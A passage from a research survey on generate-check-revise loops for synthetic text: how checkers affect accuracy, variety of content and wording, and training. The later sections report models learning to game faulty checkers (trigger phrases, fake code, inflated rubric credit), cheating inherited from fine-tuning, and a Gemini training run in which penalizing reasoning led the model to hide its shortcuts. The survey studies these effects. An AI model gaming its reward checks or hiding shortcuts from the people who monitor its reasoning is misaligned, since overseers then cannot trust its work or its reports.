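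The researchers expected unusual cases to fail more often because a model tends to write what usually goes together. Given a person with a high income and low spending, it may describe a big spender. To test this, they used a standard model of intensive-care monitoring with 37 variables and called a case unusual if its combination of facts was improbable. The arrows in the table run from one attempt to ten. The last column applies the formula above to a batch with 10 percent unusual cases:

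| Writer | Typical cases that pass | Unusual cases that pass | Unusual share of accepted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% → 99% | 18% → 88% | 2.4% → 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% → 99% | 22% → 89% | 2.8% → 9.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% → 89% | 5% → 58% | 1.0% → 6.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 48% → 85% | 4% → 49% | 0.9% → 6.0% |

With ten attempts, the large models nearly restore the original mix. With the small models, the share of unusual cases still falls by about a third or more. Even so, each small model with ten attempts covers far more of the unusual cases than a large model with one attempt.

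Cheng and colleagues also measured the total variation distance directly. For Llama 3.1 70B, it fell from 0.18 after one attempt to 0.02 after ten, and for Llama 3 8B it ended at 0.08. The 70B results fit a batch in which a quarter of the cases were unusual, although the paper gives the share as 6 percent elsewhere.

Some of the improvement must come from the extra attempts. At 18 percent per attempt, at most 86 percent of the unusual cases would pass within ten independent attempts without feedback (1 − 0.82¹⁰). The real figure would be lower because some cases are much harder than others. Llama 3.1 70B reached 88 percent with feedback, so plain retries might have done nearly as well. For Llama 3 8B, the same calculation gives at most 40 percent, but the loop with feedback reached 58 percent, so the feedback clearly helped the small model.

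The researchers also removed parts of the system, using Llama 3.1 70B and a set of health records:

| Version | Facts that the text matched |
|---|---|
| Full system | 99% |
| No checklist before writing | 76% |
| No feedback loop | 66% |
| No checker | 45% |

Without a checker, every text counts as accepted, so the collection appears to cover every case, but more than half of the facts in the texts don't match the cases they should describe. This is probably the study's best argument for checking, because it shows that a collection can look complete and still have lost much of its real variety. It isn't clear whether the version without feedback still retried failed cases, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts. If both versions deliver first drafts, it is odd that the one without a checker did so much worse than the one without feedback.

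Cheng and colleagues offer a proof that, if feedback helps hard cases at least as much as easy ones, the loop brings the mix of accepted text closer to the original mix than a single attempt does. The proof appears to fail when feedback helps the hard cases so much that they pass more often than the easy ones. Suppose half of the cases pass 50 percent of the time with or without feedback, and feedback raises the pass rate of the other half from 40 to 90 percent. The second half's share of the accepted text then rises from 44 to 64 percent, which is further from its original 50 percent. Nothing like this happened in the tests, so the measurements support the method better than the proof does.

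The log of failures is simple enough for any loop to copy. The cases that never passed made up 4 percent of the total with Llama 3.1 70B and 19 percent with Llama 3 8B. Most loops would drop these cases silently. With the log, a user can see which kinds of text are missing and give more weight to the unusual texts that passed. If 58 percent of the unusual texts passed, each of those would count about 1.7 times. This restores the proportions but repeats the same few texts, and it can't restore a kind of text if none of that kind passed.

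Llama 3 8B's pass rate on unusual cases rose from 58 to 74 percent when the prompt included three earlier successes on similar cases. The new texts may have copied phrases from these examples, which would make their wording less varied even as their content became more varied.

### Did CausalSynth keep its wording varied?

Cheng and colleagues describe the output as linguistically rich, but they didn't compare the wording of one text with another, so their study doesn't show whether checking makes texts more alike. They measured only pass rates, the mix of cases and the statistical relations between the facts. The prompt gives the writer two example texts and a list of exact values to include, both of which could easily make the texts resemble each other.

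The checker could also narrow the wording. Fixed rules extracted numbers and categories, but a small language model judged free text, such as descriptions of how severe a symptom was. It accepted a description if it rated the required fact as likely enough to follow from the text. At the chosen setting, people found errors in 1.8 percent of the accepted texts they reviewed. A stricter setting lowered this to 0.8 percent, but the checker's recall fell from 96 to 78 percent, so the writer had to rewrite many descriptions that were already right. The accuracy of the accepted text also fell, from 99.1 to 94.3 percent.

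The selection formula applies to phrasing as well as to facts. If a checker recognizes a fact more easily in familiar wording, the accepted texts will drift toward that wording, even though no rule requires it. The checker in the system for private documents had this bias at its strict setting, where it rejected valid legal claims because their wording differed from the source. The closest test for CausalSynth used 200 descriptions in heavy clinical jargon, and the checker judged 94.6 percent of them correctly. The researchers didn't report a figure for the same facts in plain language, so the result doesn't show whether unusual phrasing is at a disadvantage.

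### Repeated revision without a checker

Revision might make texts more alike even if no checker selects among them, because a model that rewrites many texts may pull them all toward its own style. The two studies of this effect in prose did not use a checker.

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. With randomness turned off, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 revisions on average. With the default randomness, 94 percent of them did. The first revision changed only about 6 percent of the text, and the last changed almost nothing.

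This shows that each abstract settles, but not that different abstracts grow alike, because the researchers compared each version only with other versions of the same abstract. They also prompted the model to leave good sentences alone and avoid needless synonyms, which probably protected much of the original wording. They could have answered the question with the texts they already had by comparing the abstracts with each other before and after revision.

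Paraphrasing is a harsher test, since the model has to change the wording every time. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row. The texts mostly alternated between two phrasings. In one example, "in this way, the filibuster serves as a safeguard" became "in this manner, the filibuster acts as a protection", then changed back.

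GPT-4o's versions had an average similarity of 0.81 (where 1 means identical) to those from two rounds earlier. Repeated polishing, which is closer to a check-and-revise loop, gave a similar pattern. Switching between models or between prompts at random did not break the cycle. Prompting for more varied grammar weakened it, lowering the similarity from 0.80 to 0.67 for GPT-4o mini.

Wang and colleagues also sampled ten paraphrases at each round and found that these grew more alike over the rounds. This is a loss of variety among versions of one text. Like the study of abstracts, this one leaves open whether texts on different subjects come to resemble each other. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

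No version in these cycles failed a check, which also distinguishes them from the length experiments, where models got stuck repeating exactly the same draft even though it still failed.

### Repeated edits with a rule-based check

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked a model to change a short program 300 times in a row. A checker tested whether each result was valid, and if it wasn't, the model got the reason and up to five retries. The loop accepted every valid change, so it didn't favor one valid program over another.

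The researchers also recorded each program's structure, meaning its layout of loops and conditions without the details inside. Across 150 runs of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the typical run produced about 10 different structures, compared with about 143 for random edits in the same language. Most of the model's changes swapped small details, such as a left turn for a right turn, within a structure it had already used.

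The random edits show that the language allowed plenty of variety, so the validity rules don't explain the model's narrow results. But the study included no version without the check, so it can't show whether rejections and retries narrowed the results further.

The number of structures depended heavily on the prompt. Over 30 runs each, a request for "exploratory modifications" produced 140 structures on average, while a request for "a small mutation" produced 1.7. The number also varied by model, from as few as one in a run with Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 with GPT-5 Mini with reasoning. Error reports in a writing loop are usually closer to the request for a small change. This helps preserve correct text, but it suggests that revision will rarely change how a draft is organized. If the first drafts all follow one template, the revised ones probably will too.

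### The backtracking test

In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy and variety in the same system. They trained a small model to write strings of brackets in which every bracket closes in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The checker, a small trained classifier, read the model's internal activity after each character and estimated whether the string had gone wrong. If it judged that it had, the system erased the last four characters, replaced them with the model's most likely choices and continued. It could do this up to four times per string.

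On 10,000 prompts of an unfamiliar kind, backtracking cut errors from 462 to 200. In a separate test, the model completed each of 100 prompts ten times, and on average 5.5 of the ten completions were distinct with backtracking and 5.8 without it. Forbidding the least likely characters, a common way to reduce errors without a checker, also gave an average of 5.5 distinct completions but left more errors than backtracking did (240).

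This is encouraging, but the test left little room for variety. The prompts already contained 25 to 31 of the 32 characters, and a string with one character missing has only one correct ending. The number of different completions also varied so much between prompts that the test could have missed a modest loss of variety. And a string of brackets has no content apart from its form, so the test can't separate variety in content from variety in form.

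The researchers then had CodeLlama, a model for writing code, write tests for a simple function that adds an item to a list. They counted only tests that were correct and different from the others. With backtracking, the model produced 71 percent of the number requested, compared with 66 percent for the best setting without a checker, a difference that could be due to chance.

Another result from this experiment is more worrying for loops that choose among drafts. The model wrote several candidates for each line, and a checker kept the highest-scoring one. The share of requested tests that were correct and different fell from 68 percent with two candidates per line to 62 percent with four and 56 percent with eight. Because this measure combines accuracy and variety, we can't tell which of them fell. But a checker that always takes the top score may well keep choosing the same few safe tests.

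Botta and colleagues also prove that checking during writing can distort the mix even when the checker makes no mistakes, as the ban on "legacy" did in the constrained decoding example.

### Accuracy without a loss of variety

None of these studies shows that a loop made prose more accurate without reducing either kind of variety. CausalSynth comes closest for variety of content, but only with the large models, and even those lost about one unusual case in nine. The variety of its wording was not measured. The bracket test measured accuracy and variety together, but not in prose. How much any loss grows when models train on the accepted text is a separate question.

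A convincing experiment would start from a fixed list of cases and have one model write several texts about each. It would compare four versions:

| | Keep every text | Keep only texts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | First drafts | First drafts that pass |
| Revision | Drafts revised on a general request | The full loop |

The columns would show how selection affects variety, and the rows would show how revision affects it. Without this separation, if a loop made texts more alike, we couldn't tell whether to change the checker or the writer.

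To compare content, people should record the facts each text states, since a text labeled as an unusual case can describe a typical one. It would be efficient to test equal numbers of typical and unusual cases, measure how often each kind passes, and use the selection formula to calculate the effect on a realistic batch. Cases that never pass should count as missing.

Comparisons of wording should use texts about the same case, cut to the same length. Otherwise, differences between the cases would hide a common template, and a loop that shortens its texts would seem to use more varied phrases. People should also compare some texts in pairs, because word counts and embeddings miss differences that readers notice.

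The researchers would also have to decide beforehand how small a loss counts as no loss. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test can easily miss a real difference.

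## What happens when the passed text trains a model?

If a loop wrongly accepts a text that is then used to train a model, the mistake can affect everything the model writes afterward, not just that one text.

### From verdict to model

A checker's verdicts can shape a model's training in two ways. The simpler one is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the accepted drafts so that it becomes more likely to write similar text. For example, the software library CuratorKIT (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) generates examples, checks them and exports the accepted ones in formats that training programs can read. It saves the rejected examples separately, with the reason for each rejection.

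In reinforcement learning, the verdict itself is the reward. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the checker gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In a common version, the size of each adjustment depends on

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of four answers passes, its advantage, A, is about +1.73, and A for each of the others is about −0.58. If all four pass or all four fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

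People can inspect a batch of accepted drafts before fine-tuning a model on it. They have less opportunity to do this during reinforcement learning, because the model keeps writing new answers and adjusting to the checker.

### How an error becomes a habit

Suppose 10 percent of a model's biographies invent a cause, like the one for the tannery's closure. Suppose also that a model judge passes 90 percent of these, because they read as connected stories, and 60 percent of the rest. Invented causes then appear in 14 percent of the accepted biographies. If the loop only delivered text and didn't train the model on it, the share would stay at 14 percent.

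If the next model learns to reproduce the accepted mix and its output goes through the same judge, the odds of an invented cause grow by a factor of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 each generation. After five generations, 46 percent of the accepted biographies contain an invented cause, and after ten, 87 percent. Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of pressure in many small steps. The odds grow because the two pass rates differ. The four Korvin rules don't cover causes, so they would let the habit persist without strengthening it.

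Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

A habit learned in fine-tuning can also carry over into reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that fine-tuned six models on worked solutions, only 1.2 percent of which involved cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models without the fine-tuning also learned to cheat, but their true performance only stalled. These numbers are too small to show that the fine-tuning made cheating more common, though it may have made the damage worse. Selecting the worked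 solutions by true success, instead of by the score that cheating had inflated, removed the inherited cheating.

### Random errors

Gupta and Joshi's survey covers 58 studies of checker errors in training. Its main conclusion is that the kind of error matters more than how often it happens.

Random errors mostly slow learning. A good answer earns an average reward of 1 − g and a bad one earns f, so the difference between them is

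J = 1 − f − g

With f = 0.2 and g = 0.1, J is 0.7, so the training signal is about 70 percent as strong as it would be with a perfect checker. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples because they favor no particular kind of answer. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information, and if J is negative, they favor bad answers.

Models can still learn despite a lot of this noise. In one study, the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and a Qwen model still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent without the errors. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30 percent, although J was still 0.4. Wrong acceptances also seem to do more harm than wrong rejections. In a coding experiment with J at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were rejections and 14.6 when most were acceptances, compared with 20.8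 without errors.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The results are much worse when a model can find out what makes the checker accept a bad answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a checker that knew the right answers and planted one fault at a time, so they could always compare the reward with true performance. The models began at about 20 percent. Gupta and Joshi give these results for single attempts after training:

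| Fault planted in the checker | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% |

The two faults encouraged different behavior. With the first, the model opened with "Certainly!" and then mostly did the sum correctly. It stopped improving because nearly every answer earned the full reward. With the second, it wrote something like a computer program, which nobody ran, and then gave an arbitrary number.

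Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases and found that the outcome depended most on how often the model used the phrase before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse if they appeared in worse answers and to a stall if they appeared in better ones. Rare phrases in worse answers faded away and did no harm.

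The false acceptance rate before training was a poor guide to the outcome. One faulty checker accepted answers close to the right number. Its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, and learning stalled. A second version accepted near misses on only one side of the right number, so it started with a lower rate. Training still went worse, probably because this checker pushed the model's answers steadily too high or too low.

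Even extreme wrong rejections did less damage. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But a checker that rejects everything on one subject would block learning on that subject, because the model couldn't earn a reward by changing its style.

Using the correct checker on some of the training steps helped. When it was used on one step in ten, training that would have stalled was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with right answers.

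These results came from small models, a simple task and planted faults. Real checkers sometimes produce similar failures. Gupta and Joshi report that training against a model judge collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems. In another study, incomplete tests for code raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on other problems, and wrong acceptances did not increase over 800 steps. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

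The most relevant result for prose comes from training a model to meet written medical criteria. When a weak judge graded the answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39 to 65 percent. There was no such rise with a strong judge. But when other judges compared answers without using the criteria, they preferred the model from before training on 78.4 percent of prompts, probably because the criteria were wrong or incomplete.

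### When the text only describes the conduct

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Developers may therefore be tempted to penalize reasoning that mentions a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

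The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (not the Cheng who led the CausalSynth study). Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The 61 percent drop measures how often the terms appeared, and the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run.

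In a comparable run where the scorer no longer received the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the silence about them. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty also caused the additional shortcuts. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other training.

A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training rewards both equally. Checking the Korvin biography for the wrong year is different, because the wrong year is itself the fault. A model's reasoning is only evidence of a fault, and training against that evidence makes it less reliable. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

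Writing loops can easily create the same problem. Suppose the writer attaches a note to each biography listing the statements it guessed, and the checker fails any draft whose note lists a guess. Training on those verdicts would reward the writer for leaving guesses out of the note, whether or not it stopped guessing. It would be better to compare the biography with the table and leave the note out of the score.

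### Variety over several generations

Small losses of variety can also add up when models train on accepted text. With a large model and ten attempts, CausalSynth's loop would lower the share of unusual cases from 10 percent to 9.0 percent. The next batch would start at 10 percent again because a separate program draws the cases. If a model chose the cases instead and reproduced the accepted mix each time, the share would fall to about 3.3 percent after ten generations.

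Variety can shrink even without a checker, because a pattern that is rare in the training text may hardly appear in the text the model then writes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, followed this over ten generations with two models of 7 billion parameters. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them.

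Rare sentence patterns disappeared first. Researchers measured how evenly the text used 50 kinds of construction. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter kept 32 percent of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions and "It was the lake that she studied", lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence structures. Irregular verbs became regular, and "wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation.

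The researchers also compared training on all the passages, a random 70 percent, and the best 70 percent as rated by a larger model. The ratings were based on whether a reader could recover the information in a passage, whether the passage was consistent, and whether its meaning survived summarizing. Irregular verb forms fell by 42.7 percent without a filter and by 15.3 percent with the quality filter.

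One measure tracked how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. It started at 0.41 and ended at 0.31 without a filter, 0.33 with a random filter and 0.48 with the quality filter. Random filtering did about the same as no filtering, so the benefit came from which passages the quality filter kept, not from having fewer of them. But this measure is more about regularity than variety, and the figures for rare constructions come from unfiltered training. The verb results are clearer evidence that quality filtering slows the narrowing, though they also show that filtering does not stop it.

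Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, used a much simpler filter that needs no language model. It measures how much a document repeats itself:

H = n log₂ n / (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)

Here n is the number of words, and Lᵢ is the length of the shortest phrase starting at word i that has not appeared earlier in the document. Repetitive text has long matches, so its H is low.

Mitchell trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own text for six generations. In each generation, the model wrote 80 documents and the filter kept 40, taking the 10 with the highest H from each of four kinds of writing. Compared with documents from a run that used random selection, the final documents had 42 percent more distinct three-word sequences, a 30 percent larger vocabulary and 19 percent less repetition. Neither a filter based on the model's own uncertainty nor one that chose the documents with the fewest repeated four-word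 phrases gave a significant improvement on these measures.

These gains are real but narrow. All three measures describe wording, and H is calculated separately for each document, so it would miss a template that many documents share. H also doesn't measure truth, so a varied biography full of invented facts would score well. The filter didn't protect general ability either. Accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning fell from 72.9 percent to about 65 percent whichever documents Mitchell kept.

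A filter can also make the narrowing worse. Mitchell cites a study in which keeping the most grammatically conventional text sped up the loss of variety, probably because the filter discarded unusual but good sentences. Another study Mitchell cites found that repeated training on filtered text eventually pulls a model toward the checker's biases, unless the checker is perfect. Where enough human-written text is available, keeping some in each generation's training data is a safer remedy, and other work Mitchell cites found that this keeps training stable.

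### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can produce?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches models anything new. Some think it mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, and makes less common answers even rarer. Others think enough training on suitable problems lets a model solve problems it could not solve before.

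Training can raise a model's single-attempt score while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each problem in a set. After training, it has a 90 percent chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average score rises from 10 to 45 percent. But with 100 attempts per problem, the original model would solve almost all of them, while the trained one would solve only half. Researchers therefore also measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

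Gupta and Joshi report two examples of this kind of narrowing. When the answer key contained a model's own typical mistakes, training pushed pass@k below the original model's level for every k above 1. When models generated their own rewards, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and gained it for only 0.7 percent, while their single-attempt scores stayed flat or rose. Both results come from unreliable rewards, so they don't show that training with an accurate checker would cause the same narrowing.

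Experiments with random rewards offer some support for the view that training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test when its rewards were random and 29.1 points when they were correct. Random rewards carry no information about the problems, so they can't have taught the model how to solve them. But the model had probably seen many of the test problems already. Given the first 60 percent of a problem, it could reproduce the remaining text 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test the model hadn't seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. That suggests the checker's information matters, but it doesn't show whether the model solved problems it couldn't have solved before training.

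Researchers could test this for prose by asking a model for 20 biographies of the same person before and after training, and having readers count how many of the accurate ones differ in ways that matter. If that number fell while the pass rate rose, training would have made the model more reliable by narrowing what it writes.
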